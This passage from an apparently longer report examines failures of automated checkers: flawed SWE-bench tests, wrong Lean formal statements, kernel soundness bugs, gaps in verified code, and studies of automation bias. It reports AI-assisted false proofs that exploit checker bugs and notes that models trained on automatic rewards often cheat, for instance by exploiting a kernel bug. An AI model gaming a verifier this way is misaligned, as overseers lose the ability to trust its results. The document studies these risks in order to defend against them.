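The 2024 reviewers may have done a good job and still left many flawed problems. They removed about 1,160 of the 1,699 problems and kept about 539. If 16.4% of those were flawed, as in the final 500, the reviewers missed about 88. That means they caught about 93% of the flawed problems if every problem they removed was flawed, and a smaller share otherwise. Because most of the original problems were flawed, missing 7% of them was enough to leave flaws in about one in six of the problems they kept.

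The reviewers' task was also difficult because, to see that a test was too narrow, they had to think of a correct repair that would fail it. A reviewer looking at the human repair can easily overlook that a function could have another name. By 2026, reviewers could look at repairs written by strong models. If a model that solves most problems keeps failing one, the test is worth rechecking. In 2024, models failed so often that another failure was little evidence of a faulty test. OpenAI adds that models can now inspect tests and code in much greater depth, which makes flaws easier to find.

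Adding reviewers helps less if they disagree about what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 repairs, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 repairs (62%). In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the engineers and the AI agents differed most over weak tests. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all problems, and the agents in 4.1%.

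Models can write tests as well as inspect them, but their tests have similar weaknesses. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models, repaired faults, and AI-written tests checked the repairs. Among the repairs that passed, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. As with AWS's translations, the repair and the tests can contain the same mistake, so a wrong repair passes.

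*SWEPatchTest* measured this more strictly by running AI-written tests on many repairs to the same fault. The best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the human repair for 59% of the problems. For only 9% of the problems, its tests also accepted every sampled repair labelled correct and rejected every one labelled incorrect. Those labels came from the benchmarks' official tests, so some AI-written tests may have scored lower for disagreeing with a faulty official test.

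## Formal statements and proof checkers that were wrong

A unit test runs a program on a few inputs, so a wrong repair can pass if nobody thought of the input that breaks it. A formal proof can cover every input, which makes it the strictest check now in use on the output of language models. But there can still be mistakes in the statement the model has to prove, the program that checks the proof, and the parts of a system that the proof leaves out.

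### What a proof checker can confirm

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language. A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement of the claim and a proof. To pose an open problem, someone writes the statement and puts "sorry" where the proof belongs. A model or a person then has to replace "sorry" with a complete proof.

Lean's kernel checks only the steps of a proof, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. Checking is also fast. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports that a new kernel checks Mathlib, a library of 2.5 million lines of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

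Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. As SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched its open problem.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. A model translating a written proof into Lean only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so it may replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still contain the faulty step.

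Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The proof concerns the hardest cases and doesn't measure how often translations fail in practice.

### How formal statements go wrong

OpenAI took the Lean statement for its Navier–Stokes result from a public collection by Google DeepMind and made only technical adjustments. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, counts 7,559 statements: 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved ones, and 2,994 simpler supporting statements. People usually write and review a statement before anyone has a formal proof of it, so they can't adjust it to suit the proof. In 2026, proofs of statements already in the collection also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, famous questions in algebra and geometry.

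Even so, contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended problem. The paper sorts these errors into three levels by where they began.

| Level | Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: the source is clear, but the Lean version is wrong | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The Lean version leaves out a condition that the source gives |
| | Semantic | 103 (35%) | The author forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
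| | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| Underspecified: the source is right but leaves something unsaid | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | The source means "for all large enough N" but doesn't say so |
| Source: the text itself is not what its author meant | Reporting | 15 (5%) | One published version says "at most" and another gives an exact value |
| | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The source omits a condition, which makes the problem trivial |

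About 87% of the errors therefore came from people or tools mistranslating a clear text. The rest are harder for a Lean expert to correct, because someone has to work out what the original mathematician meant.

A proof of a wrong formal statement can still be useful. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 mistakenly included an extra condition. The AI prover Aristotle proved this version, but its proof happened not to use the extra condition, so it also proved the intended statement. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, would also have accepted a proof that used the condition.

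Attempts to write Erdős problem 978 in Lean improved the original statement. The problem takes a polynomial f of degree k and asks whether there are infinitely many numbers n for which f(n) is not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The original wording left out several necessary conditions. One is that k must be greater than 3. If k were 3, the question would ask for values that no prime divides, which are only 1 and −1, and a cubic takes those values only finitely often. Another condition excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of the same prime, since the answer for them is no. The informal statement now includes these conditions.

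### A statement that is true for a trivial reason

One of the corrected definitions was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5. The first version required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power, using zero for powers that don't appear, so this one has the coefficients 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

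Any theorem that begins "if all the coefficients of f are odd" is then true, whatever comes next. With the first version of the definition, even this statement has a valid proof:

```
theorem nonsense (f : Polynomial ℤ)
    (h : ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)) : 1 = 2
```

The second line assumes that every coefficient of f is odd. To prove the theorem, a model picks a power above the degree of f, where the coefficient is 0. By the assumption, 0 must be odd, which is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. The kernel is right to accept the proof, but we learn nothing about polynomials from it. The pass is vacuous, as it is when the refund rule is applied to a case with no refund.

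The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the degree of the polynomial. The faulty definition could also have spoiled a problem that asked whether a polynomial with odd coefficients and some other property exists. A model could have "solved" it in a few lines by answering no and showing that no polynomial meets the definition.

### Using AI provers to find wrong statements

If a model proves a famous open problem in a few lines, the formal statement of the problem is probably wrong. DeepMind audits its collection of formal statements by regularly having AlphaProof, its AI prover, try to prove and disprove them. When people inspect the results, they mostly find wrong statements rather than discoveries. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918. The problem had appeared in two slightly different forms in the 1960s, and the draft followed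 the wrong one.

This method can reveal errors at all three levels, including errors in the source, because it doesn't compare the Lean version with the source. But it works only if the error makes the statement easy to prove or disprove, so a wrong statement that is as hard as the right one can stay in the collection for years.

The collection has other safeguards:

- Reviewers who know both Lean and the area of mathematics read every contribution.
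- The collection contains 2,144 test statements, small facts that should hold if a definition is right. A test that x² + 3x + 5 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately.
- Language models compare the formal statements with their sources and mark differences for a person to examine.
- If someone proves an open problem, a person checks that the statement was faithful before the result counts.

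An audit of a random sample of 100 statements, none of them open problems, gives some evidence of how many errors these safeguards miss. The researchers took the sample from an early fixed version of the collection and found 14 statements that did not match their source. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the intended problem. Four were impossible to prove, so they would make a good prover look worse. Only three were weaker than intended and could lead to a false accept.

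The 291 corrections are fewer than 4 for every 100 statements in the collection, so an error rate of 14%, which the paper calls a lower bound, suggests that many errors had gone unnoticed, at least in that early version. *Formal Conjectures* also warns that it is very hard to get a statement right without writing a formal proof of it, so the error rate may be higher for open problems, which have no known proof.

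A model can also interfere with a correct statement, for example by redefining a symbol that the statement uses. The researchers therefore use separate tools to compare the theorem the model proved with the one it was given, and they also inspect the solutions themselves.

### A false proof that two kernels accepted

If the statement is right, the result depends on the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had earlier helped to build a different proof checker, published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

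With the help of AI, Kumar produced an invalid disproof that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug to Lean's developers as issue 14576. They had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. The disproof seems to have done little damage. A comment in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a cheeky way for Kumar to launch his company, and adds that everyone who reviewed it, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

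De Moura explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets people define new types of data in terms of existing ones. For some complicated definitions, the kernel builds a helper version and checks that instead. The helper version omitted some parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them, and an invalid expression there could be used to prove anything. The bug was in the checker's code, not in the logic Lean is based on. De Moura doesn't say how long the bug had existed.

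Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but an unrelated bug let it accept the expression Lean's kernel had skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the disproof still passed the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

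Lean's developers therefore advised anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update Nanoda as well as Lean (Lean release notes, 2026). A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design.

### More kernel faults in the same summer

The Collatz bug was one of several. Lean's (2026) release notes for 22 July describe another kernel bug, and those for 21 August describe three more ways to reach a false proof.

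| Date of repair | Where the fault was | Who found it | Did other checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes; the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was unaffected |
| 28 July | Kernel, in the handling of new data types | Kumar, with AI help | Not the older Nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, in stored results of earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Yes, Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
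| 21 August | Kernel, in a test of whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam, with the same models | Nanoda also accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not have |
| 21 August | Runtime, in a counter that could overflow | Selsam, with the same models | Yes, checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Selsam had also found several other kernel mistakes by 1 August, which the developers fixed. Faults in Lean's kernel therefore don't seem to be extremely rare, but Lean can be defended on the grounds that ordinary work doesn't trigger them. According to later Lean release notes, the three August faults all need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter when someone checks a proof from an untrusted source.

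If developers reward a model in training whenever a proof checker's kernel accepts its proof, the model could learn to exploit a kernel bug, much as other models learned to list trains instead of finding a rule.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on the competing proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel contains too many features. Some other systems start from a few basic rules and build everything else outside the kernel, where a programming mistake can't make a false theorem pass. The Collatz bug supports his argument because it was in a feature that those systems build outside the kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too.

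Paulson also doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that Nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes Selsam had found by then. In August Nanoda rejected two more false proofs. People had gone looking for these bugs, but the results still show that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses.

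Lean's developers had already argued for this approach in a June presentation, on the grounds that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a whole project with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

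That proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure, but the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. The developers therefore wrote another version in Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the case for con-leche's correctness still depends partly on that kernel.

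The size of AI-written proofs is another problem. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than 13 million lines, and another project exceeds 50 million. Nobody can read that much code, and De Moura writes that the present method of rechecking with external kernels can't handle projects of this size.

Specialists disagree about how likely a false proof is to fool people. In the LessWrong discussion, two of them, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof with a hidden flaw will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. To count, the proof must pass the recommended checking procedure, but the flaw could also be a subtle error in its statement.

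Max expects this to happen because models trained with automatic rewards often cheat and are improving quickly. Thomas expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks experts will notice. They can convert a suspicious proof into other forms, and fake proofs tend to fail when converted. For example, if someone writes the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

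### What the proofs of a program leave out

People also use Lean to prove that programs are correct. A team of ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. They proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

In April 2026 a programmer had Claude test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs to try to make it fail (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. Claude ran the program nearly 106 million times in about 19 hours and found two bugs.

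The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. Each archive states the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it against the file. A tiny archive with an enormous stated size could make the program run out of memory and crash. This was a coverage gap, because nobody had written a theorem about that code. The theorem about compression didn't help, since it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker can write an archive by hand.

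The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. If a program tried to allocate an extremely large block of memory, an arithmetic overflow could make the runtime allocate a very small one, and the program could then write past the end of that block. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Proofs about lean-zip could not reveal the bug because they assume that the runtime works.

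Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is impressive for a program of this type, but the proofs may not be the only reason. Lean itself prevents many memory errors, and Claude also found none in the archive reader, which had no proofs. This kind of fuzzing mainly detects crashes and memory faults, so it is weaker evidence that the output is correct. An earlier study of the CompCert compiler, which kirancodes.me cites, provides stronger evidence that proofs prevent bugs. Researchers found bugs in a part without proofs but none in the parts with them.

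Errors in compiled code can affect pure mathematics too, because Lean lets a proof use the result of running such code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a false proof that the security company found with GPT-5.6. A function for cutting up text gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition required. Trail of Bits could use that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

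The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra one, that the compiled code was right. DeepMind's collection accepts only three standard assumptions, so it would have rejected the proof. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the function's behaviour within five days.

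### The dispute over libcrux

A mistake in a specification can also remain hidden because nobody runs the proof. The software company Cryspen publishes an encryption library called libcrux and advertises formal proofs for it. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, a security services company, reported five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries.

Cryspen replied a week later that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, Cryspen said that two known flaws were in code the proofs didn't cover, one in a fallback for certain computers and one in an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen's reply ignored four others, including one that could make a program reuse a number that must be used only once. It also says Cryspen blocked its account and accused it of bad faith,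 but later adopted its fixes.

Symbolic Software then examined the part with proofs and reported three errors, all concerning ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key.

The first error was in the specification, the mathematical description that the program has to match. ML-KEM shortens certain numbers and later expands them. To expand a number that was shortened to d bits, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually do this rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and is correct for the shortening step, where the divisor is 3,329. When expanding one-bit numbers, the divisor is 2, so it should have added 1.

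| One-bit number | Calculation in the specification | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1,664) / 2 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 1,664) / 2, rounded down | 2,496 | 1,665 |

The error had been there for about 18 months, since August 2024. The specification disagrees with the standard on every input for four of the five lengths Symbolic Software lists. Symbolic Software claims this for all five, but for 11-bit numbers the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

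The second error was a missing step in the encryption specification. The third was a false supporting theorem, which stated that numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit into a single bit. Somebody had apparently copied it from a similar theorem about one-bit numbers without changing the limit.

A proof checker should have rejected that theorem, but Cryspen's default settings made it accept the proofs in slow parts of the library without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ever turned on the full check. The proof that would have compared the program with the faulty specification was also skipped. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the affected parts as fully verified.

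None of the three errors makes the program compute a wrong result, because the code that customers run uses the correct formulas. Cryspen's claim about its verified code is therefore defensible if "code" means only the running program. But customers who read "verified" on the status page would expect someone to have checked the proofs. If Cryspen had run the proofs, they would have failed because the correct program didn't match the wrong specification, and the company would probably have found the rounding error in 2024.

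## How people respond when a checker is wrong

A mark like Cryspen's "fully verified" could lead customers to check less, but experiments would be needed to show whether it does.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of looking for problems oneself. It can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong warning or recommendation. A checker that wrongly accepts an output can therefore lead to an error of omission, and one that wrongly rejects an output can lead to an error of commission.

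### A prescribing checker made to fail

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both forms on 120 Australian medical students in their last two years. The students used a simulation of the software hospital doctors use to prescribe drugs. Each student worked through nine invented cases, which gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. In every case, one medicine was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out.

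In three of the cases, the software warned only about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The last three had no checker, and the students knew this. In every case, they could look up any drug in a standard reference. The researchers told them beforehand that the alerts were very accurate but sometimes wrong, so they should always check the reference.

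| Result | No checker | Working checker | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a particular safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors, including slips such as copying mistakes | 320 | 132 | 597 |

The safe medicine in the second row is the one that the faulty checker warned against. The working checker prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. With the faulty one, students missed 28.7 percentage points more of them than with no checker at all, so it was worse than useless. (The paper writes such differences as "% more", but they are percentage points.)

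Lyell and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the cases. Simple cases contained six pieces of information and three medicines, while complex cases contained 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. The table shows how many percentage points the faulty checker added to the rate of each kind of error, compared with no checker.

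| Type of case | Added omissions | Added commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 33.3 | 65.8 |
| Simple, with an interruption | 24.5 | 53.5 |
| Complex | 26.7 | 51.7 |

Neither complexity nor interruptions made automation bias detectably worse. However, students without a checker missed about half of the dangerous medicines in both simple and complex cases, so the complex cases may not have been much harder.

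The participants were students and the patients were imaginary, so the rates for experienced doctors could be quite different. Every faulty case also combined a missed error with a false alarm, so some students may have taken the false alarm for the one real problem and stopped looking. A checker that only fails to warn, like the hospital alerts that had stopped firing, might therefore do less harm than this one.

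### Doctors given wrong advice by a model

Most recent experiments study how people respond to a language model's own advice, not to a checker placed around the model. One randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

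Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if scores on the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

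All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't remove the effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against.

Experience seems to help more. In a study summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

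### Citations, labels and second opinions

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make checking feel unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

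People rated their trust at 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, citations added 0.39 points, but 0.27 less if they were random. According to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust, but the remaining 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. Participants hovered over a citation to see its address in only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers with citations. Those who saw a random link this way did not trust later answers any less.

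*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and also found that users rarely checked sources. On every chatbot, users hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet remained satisfied with the answers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. A doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to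 see support for it.

The evidence on "verified" labels is mixed. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course, students described an "expert-verified" label on AI-written study materials as a substitute for their own checking. They trusted the label because they knew the tutor who had checked the materials. The paper warns that such a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless, though it did not measure this.

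Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine handing inherited money to an automatic investment adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and others neither. Trust was about the same in all these groups, perhaps because an unfamiliar label means little to most people. News that an investment had succeeded or failed made much more difference. The "verified" adviser received a higher median investment, €65,000 against €50,000, but these amounts are hard to interpret because the same summary gives participants only €10,000 to invest.

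For tests of AI-written code, the evidence is about what programmers say they do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners who review code. Respondents were less willing to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code. Over half (55.2%) said their own reasoning through critical cases was sufficient evidence for AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Their behaviour may differ from their answers. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as AI-written had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex. Neither study varied whether the code had passed its tests.

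*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment whose setup is closest to a checker. The researchers gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants had to mark each one as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article and another had the three most relevant paragraphs. The researchers told the third group that "a different AI will check the answer", then gave them an explanation from a second model.

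This second model was a poor checker by design, because it was told to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes objected anyway. The last two columns below are estimates from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
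| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 84% |
| Second model's explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 98% |

Participants who read the second model's explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers. The overall accuracy column doesn't show this harm, because the differences there are small enough to be chance. These participants also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the article or its paragraphs.

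### What reduces the effect

Telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough. The students in Lyell's study had been told to check every alert, and most still followed the false ones. Lyell and colleagues also report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, such as training, prompts to verify and letting people experience a failure beforehand, had little success.

People catch more wrong answers when they see the evidence than when they see a verdict. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants who saw the three paragraphs caught roughly twice the share of wrong answers as those who saw the second model's explanation, but they also rejected more right answers. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that web search results helped people detect a model's false answers but also lowered their opinion of the system, which gives companies a reason not to add such a feature.

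In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

Another idea is to show people how uncertain the model is about its answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Three groups saw the model's uncertainty, one for the whole answer, one for each step of the reasoning and one for each word. These groups were right 62% to 65% of the time, no better than the 66% for the group that saw no uncertainty.

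The display for each step even led participants to check less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to feel they could judge the answer without looking further. A list of the parts of an answer that a checker did not cover may carry a similar risk. It could direct people to those parts, but it could also make them feel that everything else is safe. None of these experiments tested such a list.

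Some evidence supports asking people for their own judgement before they see an AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before making up their minds. But a trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. Judging first does not prevent deference either, since the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues had all written down an answer before they saw the model's.

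All of these remedies require people to spend time checking. HAIMEDA's expert had to verify text written by a model, and his final review took twice as long.

### When an unreliable checker still helps

A checker that people trust too much can still reduce the total number of errors if it is right often enough. Lyell's figures show how often that is. Write u for the share of errors that people miss without a checker, c for the share they miss when the checker works, and w for the share they miss when it fails. A checker that fails on a share q of the errors reduces the number missed if

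q < (u − c) / (w − c).

For dangerous medicines, u = 49.1%, c = 8.3% and w = 77.8%, so the checker helps as long as it misses fewer than about 59% of them. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 dangerous prescriptions.

| Checker | Errors the students miss |
|---|---|
| None | 491 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 222 |
| Catches 80%, and students find none of the rest themselves | 266 |
| Has stopped working without the students' knowledge | 778 |

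The third row matters because, as Lyell and colleagues point out, people tend to rely more on automation when it is more accurate. Even complete reliance would leave the students much better off than having no checker, partly because they missed so many errors on their own. A specialist who misses only 15% of errors unaided would do worse by relying completely on a checker that misses 20%.

Students left out the safe medicine 64.3% of the time when the checker gave a false alarm, compared with 7.4% without a checker. A working checker hardly changed the rate (5.3%, a difference that could be chance). By the same formula, the checker increases this kind of error if it gives a false alarm in more than about 4% of cases. If all prescribing errors count equally, the limit is about 40%. In the experiment, the checker was faulty in half of the cases where students had one, so it caused more errors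 than it prevented.

Studies of model advice also show mixed results. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The model had been right and the doctor wrong in 171 cases, and the reverse was true in only 48, so following the model could fix far more answers than it could spoil.

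In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell in 32 observations (0.6%) and improved in more. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where specialists judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, advice from an AI led them to correct 29 of 560 assessments and change 38 correct ones to incorrect.

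Averages like these can hide a single failed rule. When the lead test alert in Boston stopped, doctors who had come to depend on it were in the situation described in the last row of the table, no matter how well the other 200 alerts worked.

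## How to test a checker

In the earlier cases, people often found faulty checkers by luck, for example through a failed demonstration or a Facebook advertisement. Deliberate tests are more reliable, but each one finds only certain kinds of fault.

### Planting errors

The simplest test is to take correct outputs, put one error into a copy of each, and run both versions through the checker. The share of altered copies it accepts is the false accept rate, and the share of originals it rejects is the false reject rate, which HAIMEDA's developers could have published from the same test.

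It helps to count each kind of error separately, because a checker can have a high overall catch rate and still miss every error of one kind. The grader that Ghafouri tested caught 91% of the planted errors but missed every case in which an agent had skipped a laboratory result.

Someone who knows the checker's rules will tend to plant errors that the rules cover, so it is better to have someone who has never read the rules plant them. Correct inputs are easier to produce, for example by rewriting a reference answer without changing its meaning, as Xin did with marking programs.

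This test doesn't show whether the checker would catch kinds of error that nobody planted. It also depends on the tester knowing what is correct, so a tester who works from the shop's old handbook will not notice the outdated limit.

### Gaps in a specification

Mutation testing puts faults into a program rather than into its output. Programmers first used it to judge unit tests. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and run the tests again. If every test still passes, none of them checks the part that changed.

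*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) applies the idea to formal specifications. Ji's tool, FAST, changes a program that has already passed formal verification and runs the verifier again. If the changed program also passes, the specification does not determine how the changed part should behave.

Some gaps are deliberate, such as when a specification may require a sorted list without saying how to sort it. FAST therefore also runs the program's ordinary tests. If the changed program passes verification but fails a test, somebody wanted the original behaviour and the specification probably left it out by mistake.

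Ji first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a payment system with about 2,000 lines of core code and an unusually thorough specification. The tool found 404 places to make a change. Sixteen changed programs passed verification, and 13 of them revealed omissions in the specification, which the developers fixed. Of the other three, one behaved exactly like the original program and two reflected gaps the developers had left deliberately.

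One serious omission involved the counter that stops an attacker from submitting an old transaction again. Each account has one, and it goes up by 1 after every transaction. FAST changed the 1 to a 0, which stopped the counter, and the program still passed verification. A unit test caught the change.

The second program was s2n-tls, Amazon's software for encrypting internet connections. It had 6,772 places to change, and each verification took tens of minutes, so Ji could not try every combination. FAST kept the changed versions that came closer to passing, or failed in new ways, and changed those further. After 72 hours it had 348 versions that passed. Ji examined 22 and judged that 21 revealed omissions. But Ji had chosen mainly versions that failed a test, so we can't infer from them how many of the other 326 reveal omissions.

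The method also works on a simple rule. If someone changes the shop's limit from 30 days to 40 and all the shop's tests still pass, the tests contain no purchase between day 31 and day 40. DeepMind uses an AI prover to attack its own formal statements and look for a related weakness, statements that are too easy to prove.

Mutation testing cannot find a mistake that the program and the specification share. If both contain a 30-day limit when the correct limit is 14 days, any change to the program makes verification fail, and the specification looks complete. The method also starts from existing code, so it won't reveal a missing rule about opened cosmetics if the program never mentions them.

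### Rules that never apply

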